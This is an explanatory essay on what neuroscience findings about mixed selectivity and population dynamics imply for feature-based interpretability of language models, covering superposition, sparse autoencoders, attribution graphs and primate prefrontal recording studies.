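# What mixed selectivity and neural population dynamics teach feature-based AI interpretability

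## How neuroscience and AI interpretability describe what a network represents

A neural network, biological or artificial, is a large collection of simple units that act on one another. Systems neuroscience studies how populations of neurons produce perception, memory and movement. Mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, studies how the internal activity of an artificial network produces its output. Both fields measure the activity of many units over time, and both have to decide what to count as a part. Neuroscientists long treated the single neuron as the part and asked what made it fire, but many now study whole populations. Interpretability researchers mostly use the *feature*, a direction in the network's activity that stands for one nameable concept, and trace how features act on each other. The reasons that moved neuroscientists from neurons to populations may or may not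 apply to features, and finding out requires a vocabulary that fits both fields.

### States and directions

*Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020), a review of the population approach, gives the example of an electrode that picks up three neurons. Within ten milliseconds, the first neuron fires once, the second fires twice and the third doesn't fire. The *population state* at that moment is the vector (1, 2, 0), which is a point in a *state space* with one axis per neuron. Each subsequent ten-millisecond window gives another point. A recording of a hundred neurons has a hundred axes, but the points rarely fill the space. In many brain areas, ten or twenty dimensions account for about 95% of the variance.

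Artificial networks are easier to record from. Their activations are numbers in a computer's memory, and a researcher can read every one of them and overwrite any of them. Most of the networks that matter here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position, the *residual stream*. Every layer adds something to it:

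$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP term (for multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms what is already at that position. Since layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, which makes a computation much easier to take apart. The population state of a transformer can be $h_\ell$ or the activity of the units inside an MLP.

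The state (1, 2, 0) has a component of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2.2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) in the three-neuron space. Neuroscientists call such a weighted sum a *linear readout*, and many suppose that one brain area gets information from another in roughly this way. When a researcher fits the weights to recover a known variable, the readout is called a *probe*. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that anything in the network uses it. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) likewise argue in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* that an experimenter's success with linear decoders gives no reason in advance to think that higher brain areas rely on them.

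Interpretability researchers use the same arithmetic to make a stronger claim, the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The amount along a direction gives the concept's strength, and adding more of the direction should change behaviour to match. Changing activations on purpose to see how behaviour changes is called *steering*. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept has a direction and a state is just a sum of directions in varying amounts, from a weak version, in which only some concepts work like this. The weak version has good support, since probes succeed for many concepts in many models and steering along single directions often has the expected effect. The strong version has known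 counterexamples, including representations that spread over several interacting parts of the space. The survey concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation but not a universal law. It also uses "feature" to include curved structures, though most of the field's tools look for directions and most work on circuits uses the word to mean a direction.

### Why directions and not neurons

It would be simpler if each unit stood for one thing. Some nearly do. Imagine a unit that is strongly active whenever the token is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards blue things when a researcher turns it up. One could label it and move on. Many units in language models resist this, because they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. That is *polysemanticity*. (Neuroscience has a cousin of it in *mixed selectivity*, a neuron's responding to more than one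 variable of a task, where nothing requires the variables to look unrelated.)

The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Feature A pushes a single number up, and feature B pushes it down. If A has strength 3 and B is absent, the number is 3. The reading for A is the number itself when it is positive and zero otherwise. The reading for B follows the same rule after the number's sign is flipped. Both readings are correct as long as A and B don't occur together. If A is 3 and B is 2, the number is 1, and both readings are wrong. This error is called interference, and it matters little if the features are rare enough.

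The trick depends on the readout cutting off negative values. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, reports that as the two features grow rarer, a readout with the cut-off recovers almost all of the variance in each, while a purely linear readout always misses at least half. The number of features that fit in a space therefore depends on the readout.

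Superposition would make units polysemantic, but polysemantic units are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because they can also occur without it. For example, two features can lie at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features are not in superposition, and a simple change of axes would separate them. Barez and colleagues accordingly still list superposition as a hypothesis about large language models.

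How likely a concept is to line up with a single coordinate also depends on the part of the network. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which gives the units' axes a special status. No operation in the residual stream singles out the axes, so there is little reason to expect a concept to line up with any one of them.

The standard tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active directions out of a large dictionary. Given an activation vector $x$, its encoder computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for each dictionary entry, most of them zero. Its decoder then adds the corresponding directions $d_i$ back up:

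$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The distance term favours an accurate copy, and the penalty favours using few entries. The directions are constrained to length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. No concepts are specified in advance. After training, people or other language models name each entry based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

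In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed that this works on a full-size commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token. One entry responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Others responded to brain science, errors in code or deception, and turning such entries up or down changed the model's output in the expected way.

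These results are striking and seem unlikely to be entirely an artefact, but there are reasons for caution. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they may have missed up to 35%. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never became active over ten million tokens. Good test scores can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points did almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. The causal tests, in which someone changes a feature and the behaviour changes as a result, are stronger evidence than the labels.

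### From a list of features to a circuit

A dictionary that lists the features in a network was always only part of the programme. To describe what the network does, researchers also join features into *circuits*, graphs whose nodes are features or components and whose arrows show how one acts on another.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known method in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a relative of the SAE to imitate the output of the model's MLPs using sparsely active features, then replace the MLPs with it. They run one prompt with the attention patterns fixed at the original model's values, which makes each feature's input a sum of contributions from earlier features. The *attribution graph* for that prompt shows each contribution as an arrow weighted by its size. The graph can have millions of arrows, so they prune the nodes that have little influence on the output.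 This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Extra "error nodes" represent whatever the imitation got wrong.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer. The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the Texas step.

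The graph describes the imitation, so they checked it against the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California features instead, the model answered Sacramento. Swapping in places that aren't US states also worked, but sometimes required a stronger intervention. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on labelling such graphs automatically, reports that later work found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from a different company.

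This is about as clear as evidence for features gets, because the intermediate step can be named, it occurs where the graph places it, and replacing it changes the answer to the one the replacement implies. But Lindsey and colleagues chose to publish their successes, and they estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that understanding a graph takes a person a few hours, even when the prompt has only tens of words. The method itself is also limited because it freezes attention, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Each graph covers only one prompt, and it is unclear whether a thousand of them would be enough to work out the general rule behind them.

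### Shapes in state space

A feature is a named line through state space. Several features together span a *subspace*, a flat part of the space that passes through the origin, such as a line or plane. Some quantities, such as compass heading, fit badly on a line, because 359 degrees is close to 1 degree but a straight scale from 0 to 360 puts them at opposite ends.

Suppose a network represents heading θ by the point (cos θ, sin θ) in some plane of its state space, so that its states form a circle. The angle alone specifies a state's position on the circle, so the circle's *intrinsic dimension* is one. Containing the circle takes two flat dimensions, so its *embedding dimension* is two. If the circle bends out of the plane like a twisted rubber band, its embedding dimension rises but its intrinsic dimension stays at one. A smooth, possibly curved set of states like this is called a *manifold*.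 Jazayeri and Ostojic describe an example in the mouse thalamus, where the activity of cells that track head direction lies on a ring, both when the animal is awake and during dreaming sleep. The ring is twisted, and its embedding dimension is much larger than one.

Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that intrinsic dimension reflects which variables the population carries, while embedding dimension reflects how the circuit processes them, since the way the manifold lies in the space determines what a linear readout can extract. Both dimensions are hard to measure reliably. With noisy data, researchers have to choose a cut-off (80% of the variance is common), and most estimation methods seem to overestimate the dimension.

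A list of features could describe the flat ring with two directions, one for cos θ and one for sin θ, without losing any information. But the list would omit the fact that the squares of the two amounts always add up to one. Someone who had only the list might steer the network along one direction and land in the middle of the circle, at a state that represents no heading. Some language models also represent quantities along curves, so the same concern applies to them.

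### Movement

The path of the population state through state space is its *trajectory*. A trajectory records where the state went. To say why it went there, one needs a rule, and the usual way to write the rule is as a dynamical system:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x, u)$$

Here $x$ is the population state, $u$ is the input from outside, and $dx/dt$ is how fast and in what direction the state is changing. Vyas and colleagues use a pendulum as an example. Its state must include both position and velocity, because a pendulum at the bottom of its swing could be moving either way. $F$ is the law of motion, and $u$ is an outside push. For a brain area, $F$ describes the combined effect of the wiring and the properties of the cells, and $u$ is input from outside the area.

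$F$ describes how the system's state changes, which even a complete list of states does not. This includes changes from states that the system never visited and under inputs that it never received. $F$ also determines the system's *fixed points*, the states that don't change when the input is constant. For example, a pendulum hanging straight down and at rest is at a fixed point. If a network has a line of fixed points and nearby states return to that line, it has a *line attractor*. The network's position along the line can store a quantity, such as the evidence so far for one choice over another.

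Experimenters observe trajectories and have to infer $F$ from them. This is difficult because a strong input could move the state along the same path that internal dynamics would have produced. One common approach is to train a *recurrent neural network*, an artificial network that feeds its own state back into itself at every step, and to study its $F$ as a stand-in for the brain's.

In a transformer, "trajectory" can refer to two different paths, and a claim about "the dynamics of a transformer" means little unless it specifies which one. The first path runs across layers at a single token, such as "Dallas", as each layer adds its output to the residual stream vector. The second runs across tokens at a single layer, where the vector at "capital" differs from the vector at "state". Neither is quite like the pendulum. Across layers, each step normally has its own weights, and therefore a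 different $F$, and the steps end at the last layer. Across tokens, the weights are the same at every position, but the state at one position isn't determined by just the previous state and an input, because each layer's attention can draw on all the earlier positions at once.

### Units and connections, or spaces and movement

These vocabularies reflect two ideas of what a good explanation looks like. The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, the physiologist who explained reflexes by tracing which neurons excite or inhibit which others. On this view, an explanation consists of units and their specific connections. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, whose model networks store memories as stable states that the whole population settles into. Explanations of this kind describe state spaces and movement within or between them, and the wiring matters only because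 it produces the space.

A monkey watches a cloud of dots and decides which way it is drifting. A Sherringtonian explains the decision by cells that detect motion and pass signals to other cells, which add them up until the total reaches a threshold. A Hopfieldian explains it by a population state that moves along an axis of accumulated evidence and ends up in one of two regions, and this description doesn't depend on which neurons the electrodes sampled.

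Sherringtonians and Hopfieldians disagree about whether descriptions of single neurons explain descriptions of populations or the reverse, but they can accept all of each other's data. A Sherringtonian can accept population codes as long as each neuron has its own role in them, and a Hopfieldian can accept that some single neurons are highly selective and attribute that selectivity to the population. Finding a neuron with a clear label therefore doesn't settle the dispute, and neither does finding a simple curve in state space.

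Feature-based interpretability combines elements of the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views. An attribution graph is Sherringtonian in form, with labelled nodes and weighted arrows, and the Dallas example resembles a diagram of a reflex. But its nodes are usually directions in a state space, or patterns over many units, which is a Hopfieldian starting point. Directions may be the right units, in which case the Sherringtonian method only needed better nodes. Or some computations may depend on the shape of a manifold or the rule that moves the state, and splitting them into directions would lose what makes them work. The answer probably varies between computations, and nine cases from brains, recurrent networks and transformers provide some evidence. For each case, the question is what a list of features would capture and what it would leave out.

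## Prefrontal neurons that respond to combinations

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps animals follow rules, plan and hold things in memory. Its neurons have long been hard to label, because one may respond to a particular picture only under one rule, while its neighbour responds to something else. This is called mixed selectivity. It is linear when a neuron's response is the sum of a separate effect for each variable, and nonlinear otherwise. Only the nonlinear form changes what a linear readout can do.

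### The exclusive-or problem

Suppose an animal should press a lever when exactly one of two signals, a light and a tone, is on. This rule is called *exclusive-or*. Let a = 1 when the light is on and b = 1 when the tone is on, and let each be 0 otherwise. The two signals give four conditions, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort them into "press" and "don't press".

Suppose the animal has one neuron that fires in proportion to a and another that fires in proportion to b. A readout adds them with weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ and triggers a press if the total exceeds a threshold θ. With suitable weights and threshold, the readout can produce 14 of the 16 splits, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. For exclusive-or, the animal must not press when both signals are off. The total is then zero, so θ must be at least zero. Each signal alone must cause a press, so $w_a$ and $w_b$ must both exceed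 θ. But then $w_a + w_b$ is more than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the animal also presses when both are on, when it shouldn't. The four states are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

A third neuron that fires in proportion to a + b doesn't help, because a weighted sum that includes it is still just a weighted sum of a and b. A third neuron that fires only when both signals are on does help. It codes the product ab, and it lifts one corner of the square out of the plane. The four states are now the corners of a tetrahedron, and a flat plane can separate any of them from the rest, so all 16 splits are possible. For exclusive-or, the readout is

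$$a + b - 2ab$$

which equals 0 when both signals are off, 1 when either is on alone, and 0 when both are on.

Any neuron can replace the product neuron if its response to both signals together differs from the sum of their separate effects. A population of neurons that each combine the signals in their own irregular way can therefore support the same splits as a neatly designed population.

### Twenty-four conditions in two monkeys

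A 2013 analysis from the group of Stefano Fusi, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, tested whether the prefrontal cortex takes advantage of this. The recordings came from two monkeys doing a memory task. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four objects, waited, saw one of the other three, and waited again. In recognition blocks, it then saw a second sequence and released a bar if the two sequences matched. In recall blocks, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it had seen earlier, in their original order. There were 24 conditions, one for each combination of task type, first object and second object.

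Electrodes recorded 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, and many had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One responded when object C came first, but more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mostly to A or D as the second object, and only in recall blocks when C had come first.

The researchers then removed each neuron's average preference for one task over the other by adding noise until its mean response was the same in both. They kept the differences between individual conditions. By the usual criterion, none of these neurons was still selective for the task, but a decoder reading the whole population could still identify it. The decoder's accuracy started at chance and rose during the trial, as the monkey had more objects to remember.

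The main result concerns the dimension of the population's activity. Measuring dimension directly is hard when neurons are noisy, so the researchers counted splits instead. Twenty-four conditions allow 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, two-way splits. They estimated how many of these a linear classifier could learn and still get right on new trials. If that number is $N_c$, the dimension is

$$d = \log_2 N_c$$

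a relation that holds when there are many conditions. During the second delay, d reached 24, the maximum. Any yes-or-no decision about the 24 conditions was within reach of a single linear readout. Simulated neurons that each coded only one variable, with matching noise, gave a dimension below 8. That means fewer than 256 splits out of 16.8 million. More such neurons wouldn't have helped. The task can differ in one independent way and each object in three, so neurons that code single variables can vary in at most seven independent directions.

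The population reached 24 dimensions only after the researchers enlarged it by resampling. They made extra neurons from the recorded ones by shuffling the object labels, so that a real neuron's responses to A, B, C and D became a new neuron's responses to B, D, A and C. This assumes that unrecorded neurons respond in similar ways. The researchers also combined neurons recorded at different times. The experiment had 24 conditions, so it couldn't have revealed more than 24 dimensions. The same kind of limit matters in the dispute over low-dimensional activity in motor cortex. The gap between 24 and 8 is large enough that these caveats probably don't invalidate the comparison with single-variable neurons.

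### When the monkeys made mistakes

If the extra dimensions are useful, there should be fewer of them when the animal fails. The monkeys made enough errors in the recall task to check this for 121 of the neurons. That task has 12 conditions, so the maximum dimensionality is 12. The measured dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials.

The monkeys still remembered the objects on error trials. Decoders trained on correct trials identified both objects as accurately on error trials as on correct ones. The gap in dimension between correct and error trials remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, but disappeared when they subtracted the nonlinear part. Differences in average firing rate, trial-to-trial variability or the number of trials didn't explain the gap.

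In the light and tone example, suppose the product neuron doesn't fire on one trial when both signals are on. The neurons for a and b are working normally, so probes for the light and the tone both give the right answer. But the readout now gets 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 when it should get 0, and the animal presses the lever by mistake. A researcher who fits one probe per variable can therefore get perfect scores from a system that is about to fail. To catch the failure, they would also have to probe for combinations, including ones with no natural name, and compare successful trials with failed ones.

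The link between dimension and errors is still a correlation, since nobody has shown that restoring the missing dimensions also restores correct behaviour. Neurons with strong nonlinear mixing are also more sensitive to influences outside the task. Distraction might therefore lower the dimension of a monkey's neural activity and separately cause more mistakes.

I think a combination can also count as a feature. "Recall task, C first, A second" can have its own direction. If the average states for the 24 conditions are linearly independent, each condition has a linear readout that is zero for all the others, so a list of 24 directions would describe those states completely. But the list would only enumerate the experiment's conditions. It wouldn't show what any two conditions have in common, and one more yes-or-no variable would double its length.

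### Flexibility against generalisation

If a code represents the 24 states in unrelated directions, a readout that learns to detect "recall" from some of them won't work on the others. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) measured both how well neural codes separate states and how well readouts generalize across them. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed at once, without warning, and later they changed back. Once the monkeys had seen one or more images under the changed rules, they did better than chance on images they hadn't yet seen since the switch, so they seem to have learned that there were two contexts.

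An ordinary probe for context is trained on some trials from every condition and tested on other trials from the same conditions. Bernardi and colleagues also trained a decoder on only some conditions, such as the rewarded ones, and tested it on the rest. They call its accuracy *cross-condition generalisation performance*. If this accuracy is higher than randomly placed states would give, they say the population represents the variable in an abstract format. They measured flexibility with *shattering dimensionality*, the average accuracy of linear decoders over all 35 ways to divide the eight conditions into two groups of four.

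With the square arrangement from the light-and-tone example, a linear readout for the light trained on trials without the tone works perfectly on trials with it, but no linear readout can compute exclusive-or. If the four states are in random positions instead, a linear readout can separate them into any two groups, but one trained on trials without the tone performs at chance on trials with it. Lifting one corner of the square slightly makes exclusive-or possible and keeps the directions for light and tone nearly parallel across conditions, so readouts still generalise well. Bernardi and colleagues found a surprisingly wide range of such compromises in simulations.

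The brain recordings also looked like a compromise. Across 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, context generalised in all three areas just before an image appeared, and shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75, where chance is 0.5. After the image appeared, an ordinary decoder could still read context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation there was at chance, so a good probe score was no longer evidence of a common direction for context.

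On error trials, generalisation for context fell by about 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding fell by 5 to 7 points on average, but its estimates were much noisier and the change wasn't significant. The pattern resembles the 2013 result, but the data support a link between generalisation and correct behaviour better than they support the claim that ordinary decoding has no such link.

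The same team trained a small artificial network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. Linear decoders could read almost any of the 35 groupings of digits from its last hidden layer, including groupings unrelated to its training. Only the decoders for the two trained groupings generalised across conditions. Decoding accuracy alone would therefore not have distinguished the two groupings the network had learned from most of the others.

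### What learning does to the mixture

Activity in the prefrontal cortex isn't always high-dimensional. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons while two monkeys learned an exclusive-or rule from scratch over five weeks. The monkeys saw a blue or green cue, then a square or diamond. Only blue with square and green with diamond led to a reward.

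Early on, linear decoders could read the colour, the shape and their exclusive-or combination, and the neurons' preferences looked like a random mixture of all three. By the last stage, colour and shape had become harder to decode, but the combination hadn't. Neurons increasingly responded to the combination, which was the only thing that predicted reward. The population had moved towards a state that a feature list describes well, with a single direction for whether a pair is rewarded.

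That direction might have represented only the expectation of reward. So Wójcik and colleagues introduced two new colours that followed the same rules as the old ones, and looked at activity before the shape appeared, when the monkeys couldn't yet predict the outcome. As the monkeys trained, a decoder trained to tell the old colours apart became better at telling the new ones apart. The population had developed a shared direction for the rule that each colour signalled.

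In this experiment, dimension fell as the monkeys learned, while in the 2013 analysis it fell when the monkeys made mistakes. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference. The earlier monkeys had learned their task in parts and switched between two versions of it, so information that was useless in one block might matter in the next. Their own monkeys had one rule, and one feature, the width of the shape, was never relevant. If they are right, dimension reflects what the animal may still need to distinguish, so high dimension isn't a general sign of competence.

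### Protection against noise

Mixing can also make a neural code more reliable, and this benefit doesn't depend on flexible readouts. Neurons are noisy, and a decoder can confuse two stimuli when noise pushes the population's state for one towards its state for the other. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman calculated how far apart different codes keep these states for a given amount of activity (*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, 2020).

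Take red and blue squares and triangles. A pure code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so a red square activates two neurons. A mixed code has one neuron for each combination, so a red square activates one. In both codes, changing only the colour switches one neuron off and another on, which moves the state by the same distance. The mixed code gets that distance with half the activity. More generally, if stimuli have K features and each neuron responds to a combination of O of them, then

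$$\frac{\Delta^2}{P} = \frac{2O}{K}$$

where Δ is the smallest distance between two states and P is the summed squared activity. More mixing gives more separation for the same cost. In simulations with strong signals, pure codes made several orders of magnitude more decoding errors than the best mixed code.

Mixed codes need more neurons. With six features of ten values each, a pure code needs 60 neurons, a code for pairs of features needs 1,500 and a fully mixed code needs a million. Johnston and colleagues found that some mixing still helped across a wide range of energy limits, even when they counted the energy used by idle neurons. But less mixing does better when energy is scarce and the size of an error matters more than how often errors happen. This is because a fully mixed code makes random errors, so it can mistake a vertical line for a horizontal one as easily as for a slightly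 tilted one. Some kinds of noise in the input also hurt mixed codes more than pure ones.

### Whether neurons come in types

Mixed neurons could still fall into distinct groups, each with a characteristic mixture. Researchers might then be able to label the groups, even if individual neurons varied. Such groups would also limit how many dimensions the population's activity could have. If all the neurons in a group respond identically, k groups work like k large neurons, and activity can have at most k dimensions.

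Neuroscientists disagree about how common groups of specialised neurons are. Hirokawa and colleagues made a prominent case for them in *Nature* in 2019. According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, that work found prefrontal neurons in rats that were tuned to confidence and reward during decisions, and a 2021 paper in *eLife* supported it. Liam Paninski, a statistician and neuroscientist at Columbia, objects that studies reporting specialised cells typically use a single electrode, which can miss quieter nearby neurons with broader responses.

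In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of neurons across the mouse cortex. *Nature* published the final version in 2026, with more than 14,000 neurons from 43 regions, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* (2026). The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. For each neuron, the 2024 preprint estimates how strongly eight variables affected its activity, including the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, the reward and the movement of its whiskers. These eight estimates make each neuron a point in an eight-dimensional space, where types of neuron would show up as clusters.

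Clustering software will find clusters in almost any data, especially in a stretched-out cloud of points. The researchers therefore generated artificial clouds with the same average and correlations but no groups, and checked whether the real neurons clustered more tightly, based on a test from Hirokawa and colleagues. In the preprint, only three regions passed, the primary sensory areas for vision, hearing and touch. Clustering weakened from sensory areas towards areas involved in cognition.

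Even where neurons formed clear groups, their selectivity was still mixed. In the primary visual cortex, these neurons' activity depended on the contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, its whisker movements and the side where the image had recently appeared more often.

Groups reappeared when Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from several regions that showed none individually, and when they pooled such regions across the whole cortex. Neurons within a region mostly form a continuum, but regions differ in what their neurons tend to do. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani compares this to a map of voters, where clear regional patterns give way to mixed opinions as one zooms in. Fusi, who co-led the work, says there that specialised neurons exist but "are the exceptions".

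The pooled result shows that the method can detect groups, but the method may still have missed groups within regions, because pooling adds neurons and so makes clusters easier to detect. The preprint's model explained only 16% of the variance in a neuron's activity on average, and noisy estimates could blur real boundaries between groups. The test also left out regions with fewer than 50 usable neurons, and all the data came from one task. Fusi told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations.

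Other recent studies have found distinct groups of neurons. Salimian, Grier and Kaufman recorded nearly 40,000 neurons in the sensorimotor cortex of mice reaching for objects, and identified four subpopulations spread across all the areas they recorded. Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* (2026) reports a study in which clusters of prefrontal neurons performed the same computation in different tasks while storing different information. A test based on which variables neurons respond to could miss a group defined by its computation. The evidence favours continuous mixtures within most of the mouse cortex, at least for the variables in the wheel task, but neurons could still fall into types defined in other ways.

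### Mixed selectivity, polysemanticity and superposition

A prefrontal neuron that responds to "C first, in recognition blocks" and a language-model unit that responds to several unrelated topics both lack a simple label, but the reasons can be quite different.

Mixed selectivity describes how a neuron's response depends on the variables of a task. The monkey experiment had three variables, each with a value on every trial. There were far more neurons than variables, so the population could represent them all without compression. Nonlinear mixing spread the three variables over many dimensions, so a linear readout could separate the task conditions in more ways.

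Superposition does the reverse by fitting many features into fewer dimensions, and it depends on those features rarely occurring together. The monkey must track the task and both objects on every trial, so overlapping directions for those variables would interfere constantly. In the prefrontal account, mixing is useful in itself, whereas the overlap in superposition is a drawback of storing more features.

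Polysemanticity only describes how one unit looks to a researcher, and it can arise with or without superposition. Nonlinear mixing can also produce it, if the researcher doesn't recognise the combination. Mixing and superposition can occur together. The number of possible combinations grows so fast that the example with six features went from 60 neurons to a million, so a network with many useful combinations might have to store them in superposition.

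Polysemantic units in a language model aren't evidence that the model gains flexibility from mixing, as prefrontal neurons seem to. They might be a side effect of compression or of an unlucky choice of axes, and researchers disagree about how mixed language-model neurons are. To show that a model benefits as prefrontal neurons seem to, researchers would have to find nonlinear combinations of known variables in the model and show that its later computations use them.

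The scarcity of neuron types in the mouse cortex isn't evidence against features either. Posani and colleagues tested whether individual neurons fall into groups, but a feature is usually a direction across many units. Rotating the axes of a state space can turn single-variable neurons into mixed ones without changing which splits a linear readout can make. A population with no neuron types could still have a clean direction for each variable, and the generalisation results of Bernardi and colleagues suggest that some populations do.

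The success of sparse autoencoders in language models likewise gives little reason to expect them to recover the variables of a monkey's task. Suppose three variables each add a component of size 1 to the population state, at right angles to the others. If the autoencoder has a separate entry for each component, the sparsity penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A single entry pointing along their sum can rebuild the same state with a penalty proportional to √3, or about 1.7. If the dictionary has room, training therefore favours one entry for each combination over one for each variable. The resulting dictionary could represent 24 conditions accurately without having an entry for "recall".

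## Choosing between colour and motion in two contexts

The prefrontal studies so far tested which distinctions a readout could draw from the population state. They revealed less about how that state changes while an animal decides. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues studied these changes in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), using a task in which the same picture can require opposite answers. They concluded that irrelevant evidence reaches the prefrontal cortex, but the population's dynamics keep it from affecting the choice. Later studies, two of them co-authored by Mante, have found other mechanisms that would have produced much the same recordings.

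### A cloud of coloured dots

Two macaques, A and F, watched a cloud of moving red and green dots for 750 milliseconds. On each trial, some of the dots drifted together to the left or right, and one colour outnumbered the other. The monkey had to keep its eyes on a central point, whose shape and colour showed which property mattered. It then earned a reward for looking at the correct target, which was the one on the side the dots drifted towards in the motion context and the one that matched the more common colour in the colour context. Motion and colour each had six possible values, three strengths in either direction, which made 36 different displays.

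Both monkeys learned the task. Their choices depended strongly on the relevant property and only weakly on the irrelevant one. Since the same display could require opposite eye movements in the two contexts, some step in the processing between the eye and the choice had to change with context.

An established explanation was that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence early. On this account, attention weakens the colour signal in sensory areas when only motion matters, so the prefrontal cortex receives mostly relevant evidence and adds it up. If so, prefrontal recordings should contain little trace of colour in the motion context.

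Mante and colleagues recorded in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in choosing and making eye movements. They collected 388 single-unit responses and 1,014 multi-unit responses (the combined spikes of a few neurons that the electrode couldn't separate). Most came from different sessions, so they combined average responses to reconstruct the population's activity. This reconstruction shows the typical path of the population state for each kind of trial, but not how the path varied between trials.

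Single units were as hard to label as those in the previous section. Most responded to a mixture of choice, motion, colour and context, and the few that responded to only one of these didn't form a separate group.

### Finding the four axes

To separate the effects of the variables, Mante and colleagues first removed much of the noise by keeping only the 12 directions in state space along which the average responses varied most. They then used linear regression to estimate how strongly each unit's firing rate depended on choice, motion, colour and context. The motion coefficients, one per unit, form a vector in state space representing the pattern of activity associated with motion evidence. The coefficients for the other three variables form three more vectors.

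These four vectors overlapped somewhat, so the researchers made them orthogonal. The motion axis, for example, is what remains of the motion pattern after removing its overlap with the choice pattern. In interpretability terms, the axes are four features found with labelled data instead of a sparse autoencoder. They were reliable, in that the trajectories from one random half of the trials explained 94% of the variance in the trajectories from the other half.

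While the dots were on screen, the state moved steadily along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two eye movements, as expected if the population were adding up evidence. Motion evidence also pushed it sideways along the motion axis, and stronger motion pushed it further. Colour evidence did the same along the colour axis. By the time the dots disappeared, the sideways displacement had mostly gone, but the position on the choice axis remained.

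Irrelevant evidence also pushed the state sideways, only a little less than relevant evidence did. In monkey A, strong motion in the colour context moved the state further along the motion axis than medium motion did in the motion context. Yet the strong irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choices, while the medium relevant motion had a large one. The size of the motion signal in the prefrontal cortex therefore can't determine whether motion affects the choice. This comparison is the main evidence against early filtering. It is more convincing than merely finding irrelevant evidence in the prefrontal cortex, since a leaky filter could let some of it through.

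When Mante and colleagues estimated the motion and choice axes separately for each context, the directions barely changed. This is evidence against two explanations they also considered: that the motion pattern turns towards the choice axis when motion is relevant, or that the choice axis turns towards the motion pattern.

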